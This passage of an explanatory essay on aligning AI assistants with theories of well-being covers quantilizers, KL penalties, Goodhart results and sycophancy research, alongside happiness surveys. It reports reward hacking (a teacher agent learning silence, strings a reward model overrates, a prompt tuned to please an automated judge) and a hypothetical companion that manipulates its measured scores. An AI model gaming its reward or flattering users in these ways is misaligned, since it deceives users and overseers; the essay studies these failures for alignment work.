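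In the evening example, we can use home as the disagreement point. If the theories are equally likely, the exponents do not affect the order and we can compare the plain products, which are 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the friend and 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.8 for the choir. Bargaining picks the choir every evening until hedonism's probability reaches about 71%. After that it starts to mix in the companion, which it picks about one evening in eight at 80%.

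But no actual outcome follows when theories fail to agree, so the disagreement point has to be chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a lottery that picks each theory's top-ranked option with a chance equal to that theory's probability. For three equally likely theories, this means the companion on a third of evenings and the choir on the rest. No other mix is at least as good on all three theories, so this mix is also the negotiated outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected value.

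### Quantilizing by the worst score

A designer can have both agreement and closeness to the ordinary, because a quantilizer can rank its options by any score. Ranking by worst score puts the choir first, then the friend, home and the companion. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the choir's one percentage point and nine of the friend's.

| Method | Friend | Companion | Choir | Pleasure | Desire | Objective list |
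|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 37% | 2% | 1% | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Ranked by pleasure, q = 0.1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.34 | −0.02 |
| Ranked by worst score, q = 0.1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Ranked by worst score, q = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

This quantilizer never suggests the companion and scores higher than imitation on all three theories. A hedonist loses half a point of pleasure compared with ranking by pleasure at the same q. In return, the dispute over how selective to be disappears, because lowering q anywhere between 0.98 and 0.01 raises all three averages.

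If the scores were always right, there would be no reason not to suggest the choir every evening. But suppose the company behind the companion learns to influence all three measurements. The companion coaxes users into saying that they want it and describes its conversations as friendship. Its measured scores become 3, 2 and 2, while its true scores remain 3, −1 and −2. Its worst measured score is now twice the choir's, so an assistant that maximizes the worst measured score will suggest the companion every evening, for a true list average of −2. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will suggest the companion on 20% of evenings, no more often than when it ranks by pleasure, because its ceiling on probabilities holds even when all three measurements are wrong.

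Worst-case reasoning alone can also lead back to the ordinary. When Liu, Sun and Zheng trained for the worst true reward that a given correlation with the proxy allows, the problem reduced to a penalty on distance from the starting policy. Staying close is therefore a sensible precaution when a designer cannot say what the proxy leaves out, but a designer who can name three theories has fewer possibilities to guard against and can let the assistant suggest the choir.

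### Three measurements instead of one

Selecting on agreement requires a usable score for each theory. The Happier Lives Institute thinks researchers need valid measures for each theory before they can learn how far the theories differ in practice. It uses established measures for two of them, momentary mood for hedonism and life satisfaction for the global version of desire theory, but it has no equivalent for objective lists.

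Requiring three good scores gives some protection against errors. If each measure wrongly passes a bad option one time in ten, and the errors are independent, only one bad option in a thousand will pass all three. But if one language model estimates all three scores from the same conversation, the errors will probably coincide much more often. The requirement also rejects some good options. If each measure has an independent 10% chance of error, a suggestion that is better on every theory has only a 73% chance of passing.

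The worst-score rule also needs a common scale, though the scale doesn't affect every comparison. If home counts as zero on every theory, the choir wins in any units, because it beats the friend in every column and no change of units can make the companion's negative scores positive. The scale matters when two options both improve on home in different proportions. Add a comedy show that scores 2 for pleasure, 0.8 for desire and 0.6 for the objective list. Its worst score is 0.6, so the choir still wins. If we measure pleasure in units four times as large, the worst scores become 0.5 for the comedy show and 0.375 for the choir, and the comedy show wins. Bargaining avoids this problem because a change of units multiplies every option's product by the same factor. The unanimity rule also avoids it, but only because it leaves the two options unranked.

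Every rule has some drawback of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting system must make one voter a dictator if it always respects unanimous preferences and never lets an extra option change the choice between existing ones. Arrow's result does not apply to the unanimity rule, because that rule does not always produce a ranking. The worst-score rule avoids the result by comparing score levels between theories, which is information that ordinary votes do not contain.

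### What a veto protects

Giving every theory a veto could forbid nearly everything, because each of the three has many versions. If 20 versions each had an independent 90% chance of approving a good suggestion, only about 12% of good suggestions would pass all 20. Real versions overlap, so the figure would be higher, but a single ascetic theory might rule out both the friend and the choir.

Options without any drawback are hard to find. MacAskill and colleagues point out that no theory of well-being counts possessing knowledge or appreciating beauty as bad in itself. But they warn against arguing from this kind of agreement that an option is safe to promote, because an option that seems to have no drawback usually takes time or money from something else. For example, someone who spends an evening at a museum can't spend it watching a film, and a hedonist may consider that a significant loss.

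The visit to a dying parent scores −2 for pleasure and 20 on the objective list, so the unanimity rule forbids it. A designer could relax the rule to allow small losses, but any tolerance large enough to allow the visit also allows the companion, because both have a worst score of −2. If the user wants to make the visit, a majority vote would distinguish the two, since two theories would favour the visit and only one favours the companion. Comparing the size of the gain with that of the loss would also distinguish them, but that again requires a common scale.

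A veto can also block trades that are better on every theory. Suppose an evening course scores −1 for pleasure and 3 on the list, a night of mindless television scores 3 and −1, and the user wants both. Each fails the unanimity test alone, but together they beat two evenings at home on every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining is also sensitive to how choices are bundled, and they consider this a serious problem because nobody can plan a whole life as one decision. Applying the unanimity rule to bundles of evenings would allow the trade, but it would also let the companion back in. Three choir evenings and one companion evening total 7.5, 2.6 and 1.0, which beats four evenings at home on every theory.

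Most worryingly, the veto protects whatever the user already does. If the user now usually spends evenings with the companion, switching to the choir loses 1.5 on pleasure, so the unanimity rule forbids the assistant to suggest it. The worst-score rule gives the same result if it measures every option from the new habit. A designer can prevent this by fixing an evening without the companion as the reference point, but a hedonist could reasonably ask why that evening should be the reference point.

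### Whether an assistant can be neutral

The philosopher Gil Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that no account of well-being can guide policy without relying on a theory of what well-being is. An account that tries to stay neutral between theories adds nothing where they agree, because any of them already gives the right verdict. Where they disagree, it has no standard for deciding which evidence to trust.

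This is a good objection to an assistant that claims to have no view about well-being, but it is less damaging to the unanimity rule, which openly uses three theories. Hersch is right that an assistant choosing only among home, the friend and the choir could find the choir by maximizing pleasure alone. But the assistant has to know to leave out the companion, and it cannot learn that from pleasure scores. The designer still decides which theories to use, and in which versions, and may leave out religious ideas of a good life.

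An assistant that always deferred to the user would favour desire theories in just the cases where the theories conflict, although deferral looks more neutral because the user decides. Hersch considers a similar policy for governments, which would promote whatever people value for their own welfare. People are sometimes wrong about what is good for them, and identifying those cases requires a standard of well-being. If we instead treat their values as always reliable, as an assistant that always deferred would, we have in effect adopted a subjective theory of well-being.

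Defenders of deferral can reply that each theory has its own reasons to let people choose. A hedonist may think that people usually know what they enjoy better than software does, and some objective lists include autonomy. These reasons support deferring about the choir more strongly than about a product designed to be hard to stop using. Respect for a person's right to run their own life is another reason to defer, and it doesn't depend on well-being. On that view, deferral can be right even when the person chooses badly, but it is then no longer a way to find what benefits them.

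Hersch's own proposal is a compromise for policy, not a claim about what well-being is. It takes one central requirement from each family of theories: well-being must involve experiences, the person must endorse them, and they must be of something real. Hersch compares this to three friends who settle on watching volleyball because one wants a ball game, another wants a sport without physical contact, and the third wants a team sport.

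The visit to the dying parent passes all three of Hersch's tests if the user endorses it, because the experience does not have to be pleasant. The companion fails for the user in the evening example, who wants the company of people who mean what they say. For a convinced hedonist who endorses the companion, the result depends on whether enjoying undeserved praise counts as an experience of something real. Hersch does not yet have a way to measure these requirements and suggests an index with a component for each, but someone would again have to decide how much each component counts.

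## Can a small departure still produce a large disagreement?

An index like Hersch's needs a measurement for every component. A designer with only one usable score, such as predicted enjoyment, has to keep the assistant's behaviour close to a trusted source and hope that a small departure causes only a small disagreement between theories of well-being. That hope is reasonable for a single choice if no option has an enormous score on any theory and the proxy is not badly wrong about common behaviour. It is much less reasonable over months of suggestions, because small departures can build up.

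### A limit when scores are bounded

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses an inequality that applies when scores are bounded. Each option has a gap between its two scores, and M is the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. If a policy's KL divergence from the base distribution is d, its average gap differs from the base distribution's by at most M × √(d/2).

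Wahi's two scores are a proxy and a true reward, but we can use pleasure and the objective list instead if we assume that they share a scale. In the evening example, the gap is 0 for an evening at home and 5 for the companion, so M = 5. A KL divergence of 0.02 then guarantees that the average gap widens by at most 0.5. The largest increase possible on this menu is about 0.17, which an assistant produces by raising the companion from 2% of evenings to about 5.4%.

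This limit on disagreement scales with the square root of the KL divergence, so cutting the divergence to a hundredth of its size lowers the limit only to a tenth of its previous value.

### Rare suggestions with enormous scores

Without a bound on the scores, a KL limit may give no protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a proxy as the sum of true benefit and an error. They prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy can reach any average proxy score you choose while keeping its KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true benefit is light-tailed, such a policy does people no more good than the base policy.

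The proof uses a new distribution in which very rare, very high scores are slightly less rare. In this distribution, scores above a threshold t have probability c/t, for some fixed number c. Each of these scores is greater than t, so they raise the average by roughly c or more. The KL divergence from the original distribution is about c/t multiplied by log(1/p), where p was the original probability of a score above t. For a heavy-tailed quantity, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

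For example, suppose that a proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. The average error is then 2.

| Errors made more common | Old probability | New probability | Average error | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.08 | 100 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 | 100 |

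Both policies raise the average error by 20, but the second does so with about a five-hundredth of the KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence reflects the change in both cases. A quantilizer can't raise the average error this much because it caps probabilities. With q = 0.1, the average error could rise only to about 6.3.

If the errors followed a normal distribution instead, a KL divergence of 0.08 could raise the average by no more than 0.4 standard deviations.

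A policy of this kind may be more wasteful than disastrous for the user. In the second row of the table, 99 suggestions in 100 are as ordinary as before. The theories disagree greatly only if the rare suggestion is enormously good on one and enormously bad on another. Kwa and colleagues do not discuss well-being, but something like the experience machine could be such a suggestion. Suppose it scores 2,000 for pleasure and −2,000 on the objective list, and an assistant suggests it one evening in 100 instead of one in a million. Average pleasure rises by about 20 and the average list score falls by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08 from the original policy. If no evening could score below −10 on the list, the average list score would fall by only about 0.1.

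Capping the proxy could avoid the problem, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it backfires when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as they are in stock trading. A trading agent with a capped proxy would stop trying to avoid huge losses. With a cap of 3 on every score, the visit to a dying parent, worth 20 on the objective list, would likewise count for no more than a very good evening.

### When light tails are enough

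Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error and the true benefit are independent and both light-tailed, and true benefit has no upper limit, then average true benefit grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Independence matters a great deal here. In one of their counterexamples, true benefit follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right about options more than one standard deviation from the average, and for the rest it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of benefit. Yet the highest scores nearly all belong to middling options with large errors, so harder selection never finds the best ones. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average benefit as 0. It is actually 1, because among the middling options the better ones are still more likely to score very highly.)

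Dependence between the goal and the discrepancy can also make optimization harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* describes a goal that averages 1 and a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. In one version of the example, the goal averages about 0.01 among options with a proxy score above 100. In another version, where the discrepancy has a somewhat lighter tail, the goal averages about 0.0001 among those options, so a lighter tail isn't always safer. But when the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising with the proxy whatever their correlation.

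If hedonism is false, the errors in predicted enjoyment as a measure of well-being are unlikely to be independent. The companion is enjoyable partly because it flatters, and on the objective list theory that flattery is part of what makes it bad.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 13. The theorem,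 by contrast, describes large gains in reward with little divergence.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't show that the errors are independent of true quality. Earlier researchers found that optimizing small reward models eventually reduces true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between errors and true quality is the likely explanation. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

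Later work mostly agrees about ordinary requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. They trained a small chat model on these rewards and estimated true quality with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Under a KL penalty, quality rose at first and then collapsed. Under penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and a function of chi-squared at order 2, quality usually rose and then levelled off.

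Raising rewards to a power does not change their order, so a quantilizer would choose the same responses before and after. A KL-penalized policy, however, can behave completely differently after the change. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for Rényi penalties does not cover power-law tails like the one in the table above.

Heavy tails can also appear when something searches for a reward model's weaknesses. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to produce strings of tokens that a reward model overrates, even if they make no sense. Under a KL penalty, very high scores became more common than a normal distribution would predict, and the score from an independent reward model rose and then fell. Light tails on ordinary requests therefore offer little reassurance about a company that wants assistants to recommend its companion.

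Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tails separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses to each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. But their scores have a fixed maximum, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to it. Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns a different property, so the result doesn't show how common catastrophic cases are. It does suggest that using the same penalty for every request is a mistake. Hsu and colleagues move between a KL and a chi-squared penalty depending on the prompt. In their tests, this avoided the decline in quality seen with best-of-N and reached higher peaks than a chi-squared penalty alone.

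### Close to an imitation, far from people

Everything so far assumes that the base distribution is what trusted people would do. In practice it is a language model that imitates people, and a policy can stay close to the model while moving far from the people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a very short proof. Suppose that trusted advisers never suggest the companion, but a model imitating them suggests it 2% of the time. An assistant that behaves exactly like the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the advisers. Training the imitator does not prevent this, because it mostly penalizes giving too little probability to things people do, rather than giving a little to things they never do.

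The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of human behaviour and gives shorter models more weight. For any such model, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new event happens and then switches to maximizing the proxy. Past data fit both models equally well, because the event has never happened. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the longer model has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

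An assistant can take advantage of this by waiting for the new event and then maximizing the proxy. The total KL divergence is at most about 14 nats, the natural logarithm of a million (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). This divergence is incurred only once, so over 1,000 evenings it averages 0.014 nats per evening, which would look like a very tight limit. More data on human behaviour barely helps, because there are always simple things that have not happened yet, and the simplest of them becomes more complex only extremely slowly.

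Life with an AI assistant includes many such events. Almost all writing about how to spend an evening comes from people who had never talked to an assistant every day for a year. Even an imitator that predicts ordinary evenings well therefore has little basis for ruling out strange advice to someone who has done so.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model, because real language models are not ideal imitators. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. The agent's reward was another model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies sounded. A fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation limited how far the agent could move from Mixtral's own predictions of what a teacher would say.

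With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral gave more silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

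A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make an event with a probability of 1 in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent's behavior had probably moved further from that of real people than from the imitation. They concede that the experiment does not test the whole theory, since silence happens to be simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward. The experiment does show that the same total budget can look large or small depending on how many steps it is divided by. With the total budget unchanged, a longer conversation left silence about as frequent at 10 nats and made it more frequent at 20.

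### Asking for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what people would do. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the imitator asks a person the rest of the time. The table applies this to the evening example, using three invented models of what a thoughtful adviser would suggest.

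| Suggestion | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evening at home | 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Calling a friend | 37% | 45% | 40% | 37% |
| Companion | 2% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Choir | 1% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 12% |

If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the trusted people do, so a policy close to the imitator is at least as close to the people. If even one plausible model rules out the companion, the assistant cannot suggest it under any finite KL limit relative to the imitator. In theory, requests for help also become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

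Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a simple collection of models where mistakes could be catastrophic. For well-being, it is also unclear whom the assistant should ask. Asking the user gives priority to what the user wants, as deferral did. Asking a trusted adviser avoids that, but the adviser has no experience of a life with an AI assistant either.

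### Errors in common behaviour

Even an assistant that imitated people perfectly would be vulnerable if the proxy were wrong about something people often do. Wahi's worked example has five possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.90 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

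The proxy slightly underrates output c, but its only large error is about output a, which is also the most common. Under the base distribution, the average true reward is 0.3085. Wahi then optimizes the proxy with a method that can shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount, as a stand-in for changing a model's instructions. This raises the average proxy score from 0.75 to 0.87 but lowers the average true reward to about 0.042.

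This is a small departure by the usual measures. The KL divergence is about 0.44, and no output becomes more than 1.84 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 does even worse, because output a makes up the entire top half it samples from, so the true reward is zero.

The same quantilizer does well when the error is rare. In the text generator example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the output that the proxy overrates appears only 2% of the time. With q = 0.5, its frequency rises to 4%, the best output's frequency rises from 49% to 96%, and average acceptability improves from 0.74 to 0.88.

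Luckily, an error in common behaviour is much easier to find. Checking a few dozen of Wahi's ordinary outputs against the true reward would show that about half were worthless but had high proxy scores. The proxy and the true reward are negatively correlated under the base distribution, so the correlation theorem would not have justified using this proxy. The same check could easily miss a rare error, but limits on probability work well against rare errors. For well-being, though, the true scores have to come from a theory. If half of all evenings went on a video feed that people enjoyed and later wished they had skipped, a hedonist checking the proxy might find nothing wrong.

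Limits on something other than behaviour can be even weaker. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at finding defects. A limit on the number of words changed might not have prevented this.

### Small steps that add up

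An assistant's suggestions can each be a small departure and still together lead somewhere people rarely go. If the harms of separate evenings add up, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 at most doubles the total. If the evenings interact, the factors of two can multiply, so ten choices could increase the harm by a factor of up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Suppose that a friendship lapses if the user turns down ten invitations in a row, and that people like this user turn down half of their invitations. Without the assistant, the chance that the user turns down all of any given ten invitations is about one in a thousand. If the proxy scores a quiet evening slightly higher every time, a 0.5-quantilizer always suggests staying in, and a user who follows its advice always loses the friend. Yet on any given night, the assistant has only doubled the chance that this user stays in, from one half to one.

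A designer can instead apply the limit to the whole sequence. A factor of 2 over all ten invitations keeps the chance of losing the friend to about 1 in 500, but it limits the assistant to one bit of selection across all ten evenings. Over a year, the same limit would leave the assistant hardly any influence on a typical evening.

Retraining has a similar effect if each newly trained model becomes the reference for the next round of KL-penalized training. The exponential factors multiply, so n rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/n. In the evening example, one round at β = 4 raises the companion from 2% of suggestions to 4%. Two rounds raise it to 8%, four to 24% and eight to 82%. The KL divergence within each round can still look modest. The effect also compounds for quantilizers, so ten rounds at q = 0.5 are equivalent to one at q = 1/1,024.

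Keeping the original reference model prevents this, but a model of how people lived in 2026 will eventually become a poor guide to ordinary life. The proxy may also drift. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when developers keep updating a model and its evaluator in response to each other, the process often leaves both with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

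### When the user's desires change

Repeated suggestions can also change the user, which affects desire theories differently from the other two. At first, the companion scores −1 on the desire theory. After six months of pleasant evenings with it, the user may no longer care whether a companion means what it says. If the desire score has risen to 2, the desire theory agrees with hedonism that an evening with the companion is better than one at home, while the objective list score is still −2.

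A designer who monitored the assistant by asking users what they want would see the disagreement between pleasure and desire shrink, and might conclude that the assistant was improving. Users would be getting more of what they want, which is an improvement in one sense, but partly because the assistant had changed their desires.

The designer could count only the desires people had before they started using the assistant. This would count against the companion, but also against good changes. Someone who joins a choir reluctantly and comes to love singing also has new desires, and few people would call that a harm. A desire theorist can try to separate the two cases by asking which new desires the person would keep if fully informed about how they arose. The choir member would presumably keep theirs, but the companion user might too. The desire theorist would then have no objection to the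 companion, even if a list theorist still did.

### Sycophancy in trained assistants

Sycophancy is the closest thing to a real-world test of these worries, because a sycophantic assistant tells people what they like to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. This definition is narrower than the companion's flattery, and it does not cover users' dependence on an assistant.

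Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for how a KL-penalized policy changes the rate of agreement on a given prompt. If the original model agrees with probability p, training changes this by

p × (1 − p) × (A − C) / Z.

A is the average of exp(reward/β) over responses that agree with the user, C is the same average over responses that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. When the penalty is strong, the sign of the change depends on whether responses that agree earn more reward on average than responses that correct. A strong penalty makes the change smaller but does not reverse it.

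The factor p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so a given reward difference shifts a model most when it is equally likely to agree or correct. Suppose that agreeing earns one more point of reward than correcting, and β = 4. A model that agreed with a false belief 50% of the time will now agree 56% of the time, while one that agreed 2% of the time will now agree about 2.6% of the time. The first shift moves the model only 0.008 nats from its reference, but eight such rounds, each using the previous round's model as the new reference, would raise its rate of agreement to 88%.

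The effects of weak optimization also don't reliably predict the effects of strong optimization. If corrections receive higher rewards on average but a few agreeable responses receive extremely high ones, weak optimization reduces sycophancy and stronger optimization increases it.

In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. The direction of the reward's bias also predicted the direction of the change. This is good evidence that sycophancy can grow while a model stays near its starting point, and that it comes from an error in common behaviour, since ordinary models already agree with users fairly often.

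Evidence from deployed assistants is harder to interpret. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training gave too much weight to short-term preference signals, which is a fault in the proxy. The episode shows that a model trained on a proxy built on what users like in the moment can reach public release. It does not show that a tight limit failed, because the explanation leaves open whether a KL penalty was in use, how strong it was and which reference model it used.

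Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep the model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did before training. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. This correction leaves the original model's sycophancy in place, and it works only if developers can recognize the behaviour they want to limit. They can check whether a belief is false, but a hedonist may see nothing to correct in a companion that makes someone happy by praising them too much.

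## How much do the theories disagree within ordinary lives?

An assistant that stays close to ordinary behaviour will avoid options the theories disagree about only if ordinary behaviour contains few of them. It contains at least some, since people had to choose between comfort and truth long before flattering AI companions existed. Surveys of what people choose, enjoy and find meaningful give a rough idea of how many there are.

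### Three familiar decisions

Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkilling drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being euphoric but confused. Parfit takes the case from James Griffin. If pleasure is a particular kind of feeling, hedonism implies that Freud should have taken the drugs, since euphoria is more pleasant than torment. But Parfit also describes preference-hedonism, on which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it, so refusing was better for Freud. A desire theory that counts only global desires presumably has the same implication, because he wanted to keep a clear mind for the rest of his life. A version that adds up every desire might not, because severe pain brings a strong desire for it to stop, and after enough hours those desires could outweigh the wish to think. An objective list that includes knowledge and rational activity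 supports refusing, unless it also includes freedom from pain and gives it a lot of weight.

Parfit has a milder example of the same split within hedonism. He could spend an evening at a party, eating, laughing and dancing with friends, or stay at home and read *King Lear*. If he knows what both would be like and prefers the play, preference-hedonism implies that the play gives him a better evening. Of two assistants that each followed a form of hedonism, one that predicted how much a user would laugh would recommend the party, and one that predicted the user's preference between the two experiences would recommend the play.

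Whether to have children is harder to assess on every theory. Parfit's sample list of good things includes having children and being a good parent, so a list theorist can say that parenthood is good even for someone who doesn't want it, though it takes time away from other things on the list. For a hedonist, the answer depends on how parenthood feels over a lifetime, and Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, call the relationship between children and people's ratings of their own well-being a puzzle. Hedonism and desire theories disagree about Parfit's case of an exile whose mistakes as a parent ruin the children's lives, but who never finds out. This makes the exile's life worse on a desire theory, because a strong desire to be a successful parent went unfulfilled, but it makes no difference on hedonism.

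A desire theorist also has to decide which of a person's possible desires to count. Many people would be glad of their decision about having children whichever way they made it. If we counted only the preferences they ended up with, having children would be both better and worse than not having them. Parfit notices the same contradiction in his example of choosing between a party and a play. He avoids it by counting the preferences the person would have after either choice and comparing their strength. On this approach, someone who would be very glad to have had children, but only mildly glad not to have had them, is better off having them.

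The third decision is whether to tell someone a painful truth. Suppose a user finds letters about her late mother's affair and asks an assistant whether to tell her elderly father. He is content, and nobody else will tell him. Hedonism favours silence, at least if keeping the secret does not spoil their time together. An objective list theory gives a reason to tell him, because most lists include knowledge and Parfit's list of bad things includes being deceived. But a list theorist who also counts pleasure has to weigh the father's distress.

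On a desire theory, the answer depends on what the father wants. If he strongly wants not to be deceived about his marriage, his ignorance makes his life worse, but he may prefer not to know. We can't easily settle this by asking what he would want if he were fully informed, because he would then already know about the affair. *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant, 2020) also describes a version of desire theory from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, on which well-being consists in believing that you are getting what you want. That version favours silence. So a designer who had settled on a desire theory still wouldn't know what the assistant should tell the daughter.

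### What people choose and what they expect to enjoy

These cases show that ordinary life contains contested choices, but not how common they are. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, 2012) surveyed 2,699 people in the United States, made up of patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample, and students at Cornell University. Each question offered two options, such as a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and another that paid $140,000 but allowed only six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

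People's answers about which option they would choose and which would make them happier matched 83% of the time. In the Denver sample, 12% would take the better-paid job although they expected to be happier with more sleep, and only 1% would do the reverse. If random slips were equally common in both answers, they would produce about as many mismatches in each direction, so this looks like a real difference between what people want and what they expect to enjoy. Only 7% of the students thought any mismatch in their answers was a mistake.

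How often students' choices matched their predicted happiness depended on the decision. Among students who expected one option to make them happier, 5% would choose the other when deciding between an apple and an orange, and 22% would when deciding between a concert and a birthday. The figure rose to 38% for following a passion or a more practical career, and nearly all of these students would take the practical career despite expecting to be happier following their passion.

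If we treat predicted happiness as a rough guide to what hedonism favors and choice as a rough guide to what desire theories favor, these mismatches are contested choices. But choice is only one measure of desire. Benjamin and colleagues also asked many respondents which option they would want themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases this differed from what they would actually choose. So two versions of desire theory may disagree with each other more often than either does with hedonism.

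The 83% may also overstate how far people want happiness for its own sake, because people may predict that whatever they want will make them happy. Adler and colleagues avoided this problem by including happiness in the options. They asked nearly 13,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to compare pairs of lives, such as one in which you feel satisfied but do not have enough money to get by and one in which you have enough money but do not feel satisfied. About 60% preferred the life that was happier, more satisfied or more worthwhile. Participants gave almost the same answers when asked which life they would choose and which was better, so their choices mostly don't look like failures of willpower.

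People's choices depended heavily on which other good they had to give up. In the British sample, 77% chose a satisfied life over career success, but only 31% chose it over physical health. Every pair contained a conflict by design, so these figures don't measure how often such conflicts arise. They do suggest that when one arises, a desire theory will agree with hedonism for some people and disagree with it for many others.

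### Happy countries and meaningful lives

In the country surveys that Alexander describes on Slate Star Codex, Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives on a scale from worst to best possible. Latin American countries come first for positive emotion, and African countries come first for how meaningful people consider their lives. If we use life ratings as a proxy for desire theories and positive emotion as a proxy for hedonism, the two theories disagree about where people live best. These lives are ordinary in the sense that millions of people live them. But we can tell little from the rankings about how much the theories disagree, because a small difference in scores can change which country comes first. People in different countries may also use the rating scales differently.

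Alexander suggests that if two measures of happiness differ only a little, people who use different ones might agree on 99.9% of questions about who is happier. We can calculate how similar the measures would have to be. If two measures follow a normal distribution with correlation r, they put two randomly chosen people in opposite orders with probability

arccos(r) / π.

To reduce this to 0.1%, r would have to be about 0.999995.

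Measured correlations are much lower. In *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013) surveyed 397 American adults three times over a month. Respondents rated statements such as "In general I consider myself happy" and matching statements about whether their lives were meaningful. The correlation between happiness and meaning was 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another. At these correlations, the two measures rank about 28% and 25% of random pairs of people in opposite orders, respectively. As on Lewis's ellipse, the measures are less likely to disagree about large differences. At a correlation of 0.70, if one person is two standard deviations happier than another, there is about an 8% chance that the happier person's life is less meaningful. This helps explain why nearly everyone agrees about Alexander's millionaire and prisoner.

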